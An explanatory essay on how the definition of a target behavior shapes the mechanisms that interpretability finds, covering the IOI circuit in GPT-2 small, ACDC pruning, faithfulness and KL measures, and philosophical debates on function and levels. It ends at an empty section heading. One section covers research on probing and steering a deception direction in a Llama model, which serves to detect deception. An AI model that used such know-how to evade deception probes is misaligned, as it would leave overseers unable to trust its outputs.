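# How the Definition of a Target Behavior Shapes the Mechanism That Interpretability Finds

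## From a behavior to a measurable task

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a neural network produce its behavior. Engineers design the network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. A researcher who wants to know why a language model ends a sentence with the right name, or why it declines a request, has to look inside the trained network for a mechanism, meaning a set of parts whose organized activities are responsible for that behavior.

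The researcher first has to say what the phenomenon is. "It ends the sentence with the right name" describes a target behavior in ordinary words, but an experiment needs more than that. It needs particular prompts, something to compare them with, and a number that rises when the model shows the behavior. Together these choices form a task specification. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe a task in this field as a human-defined concept that researchers never specify formally and make concrete only through a dataset.

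### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The model first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in a table. Most current models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, released in 2019, is tiny by present standards, but researchers have studied it more thoroughly than almost any other model. It has 12 layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block.

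*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual picture of how a transformer's layers fit together. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream. Leaving out a normalization step, each layer computes an attention output and an MLP output from the stream and adds both to it. The stream carries information from earlier layers to later ones and does no processing of its own.

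Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then adds a transformed, weighted mixture of their contents to the current position's stream. One set of the head's parameters determines the weights, and another determines the transformation. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. Researchers refer to them by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

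MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, often called feed-forward layers, work on one position at a time. An MLP layer multiplies the stream vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix before adding the result to the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the layer's neurons. On a common interpretation, each neuron adds a fixed vector to the stream when a particular pattern is present in it.

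At the last position, a final matrix turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens. Adding 1 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. Because the stream is a sum, each logit is also a sum. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write this sum with one term for each head and each MLP layer, which lets a researcher see how much a single head added to a single token's logit.

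### The indirect object task

In indirect object identification (IOI), a model should complete a prompt such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to" with the indirect object, "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) made IOI the field's standard test case in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They chose it because it is a real piece of English grammar that a simple procedure can solve: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

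To make this measurable, they wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them with random names, places and objects. Every name was a single token, so each had one logit. Their main measure was the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name ("Mary") minus the logit of the wrong one ("John"). Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56 and scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time. Under softmax, a gap of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Yet the average probability of the correct name was only 49%, with the rest spread over "John" and every other token. The logit difference leaves out those other tokens, but KL divergence includes them because it measures how far one probability distribution over all tokens departs from another.

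IOI is still in use. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, includes it as one of four tasks and runs it on newer models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the practical reasons for returning to it: the single-token answer is easy to score, the templates vary in controlled ways, and researchers can check new findings against existing literature.

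### Finding a circuit

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) reviews several such projects and finds a common workflow. Researchers choose a behavior, a set of prompts that brings it out and a measure of it. They also choose the units for describing the network, such as whole layers, attention heads or single neurons. Then they remove units, or connections between units, and keep the ones whose removal changes the measure. The components and connections they keep form a circuit, a subgraph of the model that supposedly carries out the target behavior.

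Deleting a component outright would change the kind of network being studied, so in practice researchers ablate it. They let the model run but replace the component's activation with zero, with an average, or with its value on another prompt. Taking the value from another prompt is called activation patching. For IOI, the other prompt might be "When Alice and Bob went to the store ...", which keeps the grammar but has no repeated name and hence no right answer. The experimenter runs the model on this corrupted prompt and saves the activations, then runs it on the John-and-Mary sentence with one head's activation overwritten by the saved one, and records the new logit difference. A large drop means the head carried something that the behavior needs. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying in the other direction answers a different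 question. Placing an activation from the original sentence into the corrupted run shows whether that activation is enough to restore the behavior.

Wang and colleagues worked backward from the output, looking first for heads that act directly on the logits. They used a variant of patching in which the changed activation travels only along chosen routes. Only a few heads had a strong direct effect, all of them near the end of the model. Overwriting head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 cut the logit difference sharply. These heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whichever name they attend to. In a copying test, the name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues named these heads name movers and then looked for what they depend on. Four earlier heads turn the name movers' attention away from "John", and those heads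 depend on others that detect that "John" has already occurred. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that had previously done little of the copying took over. That result alone would suggest that the name movers are nearly dispensable. How important a component looks under ablation depends on which other components are still active.

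Conmy and colleagues automated the removal step. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts at the output and works backward, replacing one connection at a time with its value on the corrupted prompt. It deletes the connection if the output distribution shifts by less than a set threshold. On a related task (completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year), it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's 32,000 connections, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. This is good evidence that the search step does not depend much on who carries it out. But a person still supplies the behavior, prompts, measure, units and threshold. Conmy and colleagues also describe researchers repeating the whole process with slightly different prompts or units until the explanation satisfies them.

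### Measuring what a circuit recovers

The usual test of a circuit is its faithfulness. The experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit and sees how much of the behavior survives. Mueller and colleagues define it as

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)),

where m is the chosen measure, G is the full model, C is the circuit with the rest of the model ablated, and ∅ is the "empty circuit", the model with every component ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing beyond that baseline. A score of 1 means it matches the full model on m.

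On the IOI task, the full model's score m(G) was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so m(C) was 3.10. Wang and colleagues reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. The formula gives the same figure if the empty circuit scores both names equally, since then m(∅) is 0 and 3.10 / 3.56 ≈ 0.87. If the empty circuit instead still gave "Mary" a lead of 1.00, the same circuit would score 2.10 / 2.56, or about 0.82.

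Scores can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. In GPT-2 small, two heads lower the score of the name they attend to, which works against the correct answer, so a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full model. Mueller and colleagues point out that whether these heads belong in the circuit depends on whether the researcher wants the parts that help the model succeed or all the parts that affect its answer. Published work has used "faithfulness" for both. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) also reports that small, reasonable-looking changes to the measurement method often change the score significantly.

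### Directions, probes and steering

IOI suits circuit methods because success can be measured from a single token. Deception and sycophancy can rarely be measured this way, and researchers who study them often start with labeled examples and look for a direction, a vector in the model's activation space that correlates with the label.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, derive a direction for deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 306 true statements, each used in two versions. The opening instruction says that the assistant is honest in one version and deceptive in the other. A user then asks for a fact, and the reply breaks off before its last five words, as in "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The reply is identical in both versions, so any difference in the activations over its words must come from the instruction.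 The direction is d = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the average of these activations in the deceptive versions and μ₋ is the average in the honest ones. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists other methods, which use a single pair of prompts, work on individual attention heads, or take the main axis of variation among many differences.

A direction can be used for probing or steering. A probe is a simple classifier that projects a new activation onto the direction and uses the result as a score for the property. The probe's direction can also come from logistic regression instead of subtracting averages. The standard metric for a probe is AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model runs and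 observes how the output changes.

A good probe alone shows little about mechanism. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, warn that a property can be readable from an activation even if the model doesn't use it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment in three models, and in every case the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that steered best. The effect of steering also depends on what is measured. In one of Bajwa and Poesio's tests, with role-play scenarios, steering moved the model's yes-or-no verdict on whether a transcript was deceptive about a third of the way from its honest value to its deceptive one. But the replies that the model wrote under steering hardly changed. Another model rated how deceptive they were, and its ratings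 moved by at most 1.3 points on a ten-point scale, though nobody had checked those ratings against human ones. Whether the direction "controls deception" therefore depends on whether the phrase refers to the model's verdicts or its replies.

The labels also matter. On held-out statements constructed like the training data, three of Bajwa and Poesio's five probes scored 1.000. On the role-play scenarios, where the reply is either a lie or the truth, the best score was 0.706. The role-play scenarios are a transfer test, and part of the drop may come from the small model, since an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.964 on the same scenarios. But the two sets also use different criteria for labeling an example "deceptive".

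### The parts of a task specification

Both families of methods, then, rest on the same few choices.

| Part | IOI circuit | Deception direction |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Sentences from 15 templates | 306 true statements, each cut short |
| Comparison case | The same templates with three unrelated names | The same statement under an instruction to be honest |
| Output measure | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | AUROC for the probe; a yes-or-no verdict or a rating of replies for steering |
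| Labeling rule | Not needed, since the template fixes the answer | Deceptive if the instruction says so |

Even a model's measured accuracy depends on these choices. GPT-2 small gets IOI right 99.3% of the time when "right" means scoring the correct name above the other one. Mueller and colleagues, who had the model produce its most probable continuation, recorded 92%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7%. The prompts also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the scoring rule alone. Mueller and colleagues also argue that the comparison prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces a name with a random one, they argue, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, which is different from producing the indirect object.

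Deciding which prompts to include raises the same difficulty. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" into the middle of their prompts. "Mary" was still the right answer, but GPT-2 small scored "John" higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting a sentence that repeated "John" instead did not reduce its accuracy. Two researchers who disagreed about whether the new prompts count as IOI would be explaining different patterns of success and failure, perhaps with different heads. If changing one part of the specification changes the mechanism they find, has one of them made an error, or have they explained two different things?

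## The philosophical debate over what a mechanism is for

Philosophers of biology and neuroscience have argued about the same problem for decades, though they mostly agree that every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon. For example, the heart pumps blood by one mechanism and makes a sound by another, but there is no mechanism of the heart as such. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) calls this a "consequential truism" and credits it to a 1971 work by the biologist Stuart Kauffman. Philosophers sometimes call it Glennan's Law, after Stuart Glennan, who built a definition of mechanism around it in 1996.

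The truism matters because the phenomenon determines what belongs to the mechanism. A part is a component only if it is relevant to the phenomenon. Kaiser's *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms* contrasts this with the ordinary notion of a part. A membrane separates a muscle fiber from its surroundings, but the mechanism of contraction excludes much of what is inside the membrane and includes neurotransmitters outside it. Similarly, 118 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small are parts of the model but not components of Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI.

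Carl Craver proposed the test of relevance that philosophers have discussed most. Under this test, a part of a system is a component of the mechanism for a behavior if changing the part changes the behavior and changing the behavior changes the part. Ablating an attention head tests the first condition, and recording the head while the model runs on a different prompt tests the second. Before running either experiment, the experimenter needs a behavior and a way to detect changes in it.

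Dewhurst and Isaac (2021), in *The Ups and Downs of Mechanism Realism*, and in an earlier draft, *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism*, use the heart to show how an idea of what a mechanism does directs attention to particular parts. Galen, a second-century physician, thought that the heart moved clean blood past blood carrying waste, which the lungs then expelled, so he took the wall down the middle of the heart for a filter. William Harvey, in the seventeenth century, compared the heart to a pump and so focused on the ventricles, which expel the blood, and the valves, which stop it from flowing back. An account of the heart as a pump can leave out its color and sound. Both men started with an idea of what the heart does, though researchers often revise such ideas once they know the parts better.

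### What gives a part its function

A heartbeat circulates blood and makes a thumping noise. Nearly everyone would call circulation the heart's function and the noise a side effect, even though the same contraction causes both. The problem of function individuation is how to decide which effects are functions and when two functions are the same.

Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, rejected the then nearly universal assumption that naming a part's function explains why the part is there. Suppose a stone falls from a ruined building onto a mosaic, and for centuries the local people tell the time by its shadow. Telling the time is the stone's function, but nobody put it there for that purpose. On Cummins's view, a function explains how some larger system works. The heart's function is to pump because that is how it contributes to the circulatory system's capacity to carry food, oxygen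 and wastes around the body. A function is a causal role, relative to a capacity that someone has chosen to analyze. Craver, in *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy*, later applied this idea to mechanisms, where a part's role depends on its place in an organized whole.

A component can also have a function without being necessary. Cummins points out that the left kidney removes waste from the blood, even though a person whose right kidney works can do without it. Similarly, other heads in GPT-2 small can take over from the name movers, but that does not show that the name movers had no role while they were working.

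The weakness of the causal-role account is that it allows a function to be defined relative to any capacity. A doctor explaining how a stethoscope can reveal disease may analyze the heart's capacity to make noise, which gives the thumping a function. The account also makes it hard to say that a part has failed, since the part's function is just whatever it contributes. For a trained network, though, this permissiveness fits what researchers already do. Heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 are name movers relative to IOI and might play another role in another task. The two heads that work against the correct answer have a function relative to the probabilities the model actually gives, but not relative to getting IOI right.

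Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander instead proposed a selected-effects account, on which a part's function is the effect that helped its bearer's ancestors survive and reproduce. The heart's function is therefore to pump blood rather than to make a thumping sound. The account also gives a clear sense of failure, since a heart that no longer pumps after a heart attack isn't doing what evolution selected hearts for. Justin Garson extends the idea to other selective processes, including learning, technological design and the pruning of synapses in the brain. He defines a trait's function as whatever it did that made it spread or persist in a population better than the alternatives (as reported in Fresco, Artiga and Wolf, 2024, *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*).

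Training could serve as the selection process here. Each training step compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Effects that reduce error tend to persist, and a selected-effects theorist could count them as functions. But this error is measured over the whole training text, and sentences like the John-and-Mary ones are a tiny fraction of it. Training may have favored the name movers for something broader, such as copying whichever name the earlier heads do not suppress. In that case, identifying the indirect object might not be the function of any component, even though the model does it well.

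This affects what counts as a failure. GPT-2 small was wrong far more often when Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" into their prompts, so that both names were repeated. A researcher who thinks the circuit is for finding indirect objects will call this a malfunction. But if training selected some of the circuit's heads for suppressing repeated names, those heads may have been performing their function.

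The analogy with evolution is loose, however, because training adjusts one network rather than selecting from a population of networks. One could treat the connections inside the network as the population, as Garson's example of synaptic pruning suggests, but that would need a separate argument. Accounts that define function by selection history also imply that two systems with the same structure can have different functions if their histories differ. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* presents this as a problem for anyone who explains a system by its present organization. Two networks with the same weights would respond identically to every ablation, regardless of how they got those weights, so ablation alone cannot establish a selected function. A researcher would also need evidence from training, such as earlier saved versions of the model.

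Selected functions depend on a thing's past, but they may still help explain how it works now. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that physiologists rely on a notion of normal, proper function when they explain how bodies and brains operate, and that selected functions can serve as that notion even though they lack the relevant causal power. For instance, to describe how a healthy heart works, a textbook writer needs some way of saying which hearts are healthy.

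Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini hold that an effect is a function if it contributes to an objective goal of the organism, such as survival. *Teleological Functions* (2021), a blog post by Piccinini, presents this as an underappreciated alternative to causal roles and selected effects. The account depends on present goals rather than history, but critics object that it only moves the difficulty to explaining why survival counts as a goal. A language model has no obvious counterpart to survival. Candidates include low prediction error and the purposes of the people who build the model, but these can conflict. For example, a component that helps predict insults in web text reduces error but may work against a company that wants a polite assistant.

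Craver gives up the search for such a foundation. In a 2013 chapter, he argues that the world contains causal relationships but no true functions. On this view, called function perspectivalism, someone who says that hearts are for pumping is taking a perspective from which some causal relationships matter and others do not. The view develops Cummins's idea and allows the same research on a trained network. But it also denies that anything about the network or its training makes copying names the true function of head 9.9 independently of what the researcher wants to explain.

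### Whether levels depend on perspective too

Craver combines this view of functions with a more realist view of mechanisms. In his account, mechanisms contain other mechanisms. The circulatory system contains the heart, the heart contains muscle cells, and each of these is a mechanism. He has defended this hierarchy as a description of how the things that biologists and neuroscientists study are really built. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that he cannot consistently hold both views.

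The argument relies on a principle that Craver himself defends with William Bechtel, that causes and their effects are always at the same level. On their view, light-sensitive pigment is a component of the eye, so it does not cause the eye to turn light into nerve signals. The eye as a whole interacts with the light and the brain. Things that interact causally are therefore at the same level, and their components are at a lower one. But a researcher decides which interactions to count by specifying the system's function, so a different function picks out different interactions and therefore different levels.

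Which parts of a mechanism seem natural depends on the purpose one has in mind. One objection is that the parts come first, since anyone can see the gears, chains and weights of a grandfather clock without knowing what it is for. But one could equally divide the clock into left and right halves, or into metal and wooden pieces. The gears look like the natural parts to someone thinking about timekeeping, while someone who wants a doorstop will care about other properties.

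Dewhurst and Isaac use evidence from neuroscience to argue that the various sets of levels don't fit together into one large hierarchy. In ordinary synaptic transmission, one neuron releases chemicals that act on another, so the two neurons are on the same level. In ephaptic coupling, a group of neurons generates an electromagnetic field by firing, and this field affects the firing of a single neuron. Experimenters first demonstrated the effect in the 1940s. In 2019 Chiang and colleagues severed hippocampal tissue to rule out synaptic transmission and found that slow waves still spread through it. The group's coordinated activity makes up the field, which puts the field a level above the neurons in the group. But the field also interacts with its target neuron, which puts it on the target's level. If a synapse also connects the target to a neuron in the group, those two neurons are on the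 same level for synaptic transmission but on different levels for ephaptic coupling.

The draft also gives the conflict in symbols. For any entity x, let F(x) contain everything that is a part of x, or that x is a part of, at any remove. Let [x] contain everything linked to x by a chain of causal interactions. A strict hierarchy requires that

F(x) ∩ [x] = ∅ for every x,

which means that nothing can be both a part of x and linked to x by causal interactions. Call the field E, its target neuron a, and the neuron in the group b. E interacts with a, and a interacts with b, so b is in [E]. But b is also one of the neurons that make up E, so b is in F(E) as well.

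A transformer's computation can similarly be described in two ways, both arithmetically correct. Circuit researchers draw a connection from one head to a later one, which treats the two heads as components at the same level. But the later head reads the residual stream, which includes the summed outputs of many earlier components. Someone who studies directions may treat the whole stream vector as what acts on the later head, and the earlier head's output as only one part of it.

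Craver could reply that he always meant levels to be local. On this view, synaptic transmission and ephaptic coupling each have their own hierarchy, and there is no reason to expect the levels in mechanisms of different phenomena to match. This is a good answer to the draft, but it is harder to give to the published version, where Dewhurst and Isaac treat ephaptic coupling and synaptic transmission as contributors to the same phenomenon, the firing of neurons. If they are right, specifying the phenomenon does not determine a single set of levels. Their argument is less convincing if "the firing of neurons" is a loose name for several phenomena, since a more careful definition might then give each phenomenon a single set of levels.

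Craver could also give up the levels and keep the rest. Perspectivalism about functions does not affect entities, causal interactions or part-whole relations, and threatens only the rule that ties them together. He had already moved partway toward this position in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009), where he argued that convention cannot be eliminated from decisions about where one mechanism ends and another begins. A defender of selected effects could also say that evolution selected synaptic transmission and not ephaptic coupling, so only the synaptic hierarchy is real. Craver cannot say this, because he denies that one function is more genuine than another. At the end of the draft, one of its two authors looks for a weaker realism, while the other returns to the search for real functions.

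The weaker realism seems to be enough for interpretability. An ablation experiment requires a model to have components that affect one another, but heads and layers need not form the only correct hierarchy.

### A gate that computes both AND and OR

In computing, "function" also has a mathematical sense, a rule that assigns an output to each input. Here too, the physical facts can leave open which function a device computes. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes an electronic gate whose two inputs and one output each carry either a low voltage (0.2–0.7 V) or a high one (1.0–1.5 V).

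| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading high as true | Reading low as true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| low | high | low | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| high | low | low | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |

Suppose a logic gate outputs a high voltage when both inputs are high and a low voltage otherwise. If high means true, the gate computes AND. If low means true, the output is true when at least one input is true, so the gate computes OR. The voltages are the same under both readings, and nothing in the gate determines which reading is correct.

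AND and OR are duals, which means that swapping true and false throughout turns one into the other. Some functions, such as NOT and the majority value of three inputs, are unchanged by the swap. These self-dual functions avoid the problem, but they are rare. Of the 2^(2^n) Boolean functions of n inputs, 2^(2^(n−1)) are self-dual, which is 4 out of 16 for two inputs but only 1 in 65,536 for five. The calculation treats every function as equally likely, so it is weak evidence about the circuits that evolution or training produces. It does show that size alone does not let a system avoid the problem.

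The same problem arises in arithmetic as with true and false. A box that adds two voltages also multiplies if we read the voltages as logarithms. Inputs of 2 and 3 give an output of 5, and since 10² × 10³ = 10⁵, the same run can count as multiplying 100 by 1,000. Fresco and colleagues find a real case in the locust, which has a neuron that responds to objects on a collision course. Neuroscientists asked whether this neuron adds or multiplies its signals for the object's apparent size and angular velocity. Their recordings favored multiplication. Roughly, the neuron's dendrites compress the incoming signals logarithmically, a zone further along adds the results, and the site where nerve impulses start exponentiates the sum. The neuron as a whole multiplies, but "adds" and "multiplies" describe the adding zone equally well when it is considered on its own.

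Fresco and colleagues accept this indeterminacy. They hold that there is often no fact about which function a physical system computes, and that a scientist who says "this circuit computes AND" must also give a reason for preferring that description to OR. In the locust, the reason comes from what happens before and after the adding zone. If the neighboring structures are also ambiguous, the most anyone can say is that the zone multiplies relative to a particular reading of its neighbors. Fresco and colleagues also speculate that brains exploit the ambiguity by using one structure for several purposes.

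Others want a definite answer. Oron Shagrir and Mark Sprevak, among others, look for it in content, meaning what the physical states represent. If a high voltage represents truth, the gate computes AND. This answer depends on a theory of representation, and philosophers have not agreed on one. In a language model, the vocabulary settles what each logit represents. A fixed table pairs each logit with a token, so nobody can read the logit for "Mary" as the logit for "John". No such table exists for the activations inside the network, so researchers have to argue for what those represent.

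Fresco, Artiga and Wolf use a system's wider role to determine what it computes. They imagine a plankton with two light sensors that each register no light, dim light or bright light. It drifts when neither sensor registers light, swims upward when both register bright light, and moves sideways otherwise. If we group dim light with darkness, and sideways movement with drifting, the plankton computes AND, because it swims upward only when both sensors register bright light. If we instead group dim light with bright light, and sideways movement with swimming upward, it computes OR, because it moves when either sensor registers any light. They argue that how the response benefits the animal can decide between the two descriptions. If the response evolved because it brings the plankton to food near the surface, the system computes AND. If it evolved because it carries the plankton away from competitors,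 the system computes OR. A system with both histories can compute both. Sometimes the evolutionary history isn't needed, because another part of the animal uses the output in only one of the two ways.

Because this reply depends on evolutionary history, it has strange results. Suppose half of the plankton move to a new environment, where no part of the animal uses the output any longer. The same nervous system would then compute in the old environment but not in the new one. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf accept this. The narrower version of their reply, based only on which parts use an output, suits a trained network better, because a researcher can check which later components respond to a given head and how strongly.

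Piccinini denies that relabeling is a problem. He calls swapping the names "true" and "false" "a purely observer-dependent maneuver" that makes no difference to how the gate works. He takes grouping more seriously, because it matters whether a system distinguishes two kinds of input or three. He argues that a system usually performs its maximal task, the one that uses all the distinctions it responds to. On this view, the plankton computes a three-valued function rather than AND or OR. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf object that engineers often build a computer's arithmetic unit with more inputs than any single operation needs, so systems do not always perform their maximal task.

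The difference between relabeling and regrouping is useful for probes, whoever is right about plankton. Reversing the sign of Bajwa and Poesio's deception direction is harmless relabeling, because it turns the direction into an honesty direction and only flips the sign of every example's score. Moving the line between deceptive and honest examples before computing the direction is regrouping. Some examples change sides, which changes the two averages and may produce a different direction.

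### What interests can change

The claim that functions depend on the explainer's interests can mean that interests select which parts are relevant, that they settle how to describe a computation, or that they alter the causal facts, so that what a component does to the rest of the system depends on who is asking. The heart example supports the first reading and the gate example supports the second, but neither supports the third.

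Galen and Harvey looked for different parts, but they also disagreed about whether blood passes through the wall down the middle of the heart. In a healthy adult it does not, whatever anyone wants to explain. Galen's theory drew his attention to the wall but had no effect on whether blood could pass through it. Kaiser gives the realist's general version of this point. Scientists choose phenomena to suit their interests, but once they have specified a phenomenon precisely enough, the boundaries of its mechanism no longer depend on those interests. Bechtel disagrees and holds that scientists impose the boundaries. But he thinks they draw them around entities and activities in nature, and he does not suggest that drawing a boundary changes what those entities do. The selected-effects account doesn't imply this either, since Neander grants that selected functions lack the relevant causal power.

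Likewise, a person who reads the gate as AND and a person who reads it as OR will predict the same output voltage for every pair of input voltages. If the choice of description altered the causal facts, their predictions would differ in at least one row of the table.

For a neural network, the separation is easy to write down. When the model runs on a prompt x with component c overwritten by a value v, it produces a probability distribution over next tokens, p(x, c, v). Once training has ended, the weights and architecture determine p for every choice of x, c and v. Researchers choose, based on their interests, which of these runs to carry out and what number m(p) to compute from each. Replacing the logit difference with another measure changes m but not p. Choosing another prompt or replacement value gives a different distribution, but repeating the original run still gives the original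 one. A company that wants its model to refuse less often can change p by retraining, because retraining alters the weights.

Two researchers who use different task specifications can therefore report different mechanisms without contradicting each other, as long as each states which specification they used. If they report different numbers for the same model, x, c, v and m, at least one of them has made an error.

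## The output measure: logit difference or the full distribution

The output measure is the easiest part of a task specification to vary, because a single run of the model produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and a researcher can compute many measures from those probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several, since agreement among them is stronger evidence than any one alone. But an automated search has to use a single measure to decide which components to keep, and choosing a different reasonable measure can change which ones it keeps.

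### Four measures

For a prompt whose right answer is "Mary" and whose wrong answer is "John", the logit difference is z(Mary) − z(John), where z is a token's logit. This equals ln(P(Mary)/P(John)), where P is a token's probability, so it describes only how the model divides probability between the two names. It stays the same if both logits change by the same amount or if only other tokens' logits change.

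The probability difference is P(Mary) − P(John). Other tokens do affect it, because all the probabilities must sum to 1. But the difference is zero whether each name has a probability of 0.45 or 0.05. Researchers often use this measure when a prompt has several acceptable answers, because the probabilities of a set of tokens can be added. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) uses it to compare all singular verbs with all plural verbs, and uses the logit difference for tasks with one right token and one wrong one.

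Accuracy is the share of prompts that the model gets right, where "right" can mean that it scores "Mary" above "John" or above every other token. Either way, accuracy ignores the margin, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10.

KL divergence compares two whole distributions. If P is the intact model's distribution and Q is the distribution after an ablation, then

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln(P(i)/Q(i)),

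where the sum runs over every token i. The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is natural. The result is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The formula doesn't mention a correct answer, so KL cannot separate a change that helps the model from one that harms it. It also gives little weight to tokens that the intact model considered improbable.

### A worked example

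Suppose a model's vocabulary contains only "Mary", "John", "the" and "it", with logits of 5, 2, 3 and 1. Part A of the model adds 3 to the logits of both names. Part B adds 3 to "Mary" alone. Part C adds 2 to "the" and subtracts 2 from "it". The table shows the effect of removing each part separately.

| | Intact | Without A | Without B | Without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits (Mary, John, the, it) | 5, 2, 3, 1 | 2, −1, 3, 1 | 2, 2, 3, 1 | 5, 2, 1, 3 |
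| Logit difference | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Probability of "Mary" | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Probability difference | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.79 |
| Most probable token | Mary | the | the | Mary |
| KL from the intact model (nats) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.19 |

By the softmax formula, KL is the average drop in the logits, weighted by the probabilities before the removal, minus ln(Z/Z′), where Z and Z′ are the sums of the exponentials of the logits before and after the removal. Removing A lowers the logits of both names by 3. Together the names had a probability of 0.872, so KL is 3 × 0.872 − ln(178.6/30.6) = 2.62 − 1.77 = 0.85. Removing B lowers only the logit of "Mary", which had a probability of 0.831, so KL is 3 × 0.831 − ln(178.6/37.6) = 2.49 − 1.56 = 0.93.

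B is the whole mechanism when we measure logit difference, but when we measure KL, A and B matter about equally and C matters a little. Logit difference detects only the part that chooses between the names, while KL also detects the part that makes a name likely in the first place.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) imagine an attention head like A, which boosts every name. They argue that the head, though important, "should not be viewed as part of the IOI circuit". That is reasonable if the target behavior is choosing the indirect object over the subject. But if the target behavior is finishing the sentence with the right name, A is necessary, because without it the most probable next token is "the". The problem also occurs in real models, since GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of only 49%. Mueller and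 colleagues note in a footnote that no measure is perfect and that "the metric defines the task". In this example, logit difference and the full distribution define different tasks, and each is correct for the task it defines.

### ACDC's pruning rule

Conmy and colleagues built their search algorithm, ACDC, around KL. Write G for the full model and H for what remains of it at some point in the search. At the start, H is all of G. As ACDC works back from the output, it tries deleting each connection in turn. If H′ is the model that results, the algorithm makes the deletion permanent when

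D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H) < τ,

where D is the KL divergence averaged over the prompts and τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

The left-hand side is the increase in KL from removing one more connection, so it depends on what the search has already removed. In the worked example, removing both A and B gives a KL of 3.08, far more than 0.85 and 0.93 combined. With τ set to 1, if the search tries A first, it removes A, which adds 0.85, and then keeps B, because removing B would now add 2.23. If it tries B first, it removes B, which adds 0.93, and keeps A. The order therefore determines which part the circuit contains. A threshold of 0.5 would keep both parts in either order. Conmy and colleagues always worked from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower, and they report one task in which the order affected the result.

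On IOI, a threshold of 0.0575 gave a circuit with nine heads, all from the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. It left out the two negative heads, which lower the correct name's score. These two heads appeared when Conmy and colleagues reduced the threshold to about 0.004, which kept 443 of 32,923 connections. But the larger circuit also contained heads that Wang and colleagues had not reported, such as 9.2 and 11.11. These could be errors, or they could affect the output in ways that the logit difference doesn't measure, as part A does.

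### Maximizing a score or matching the model

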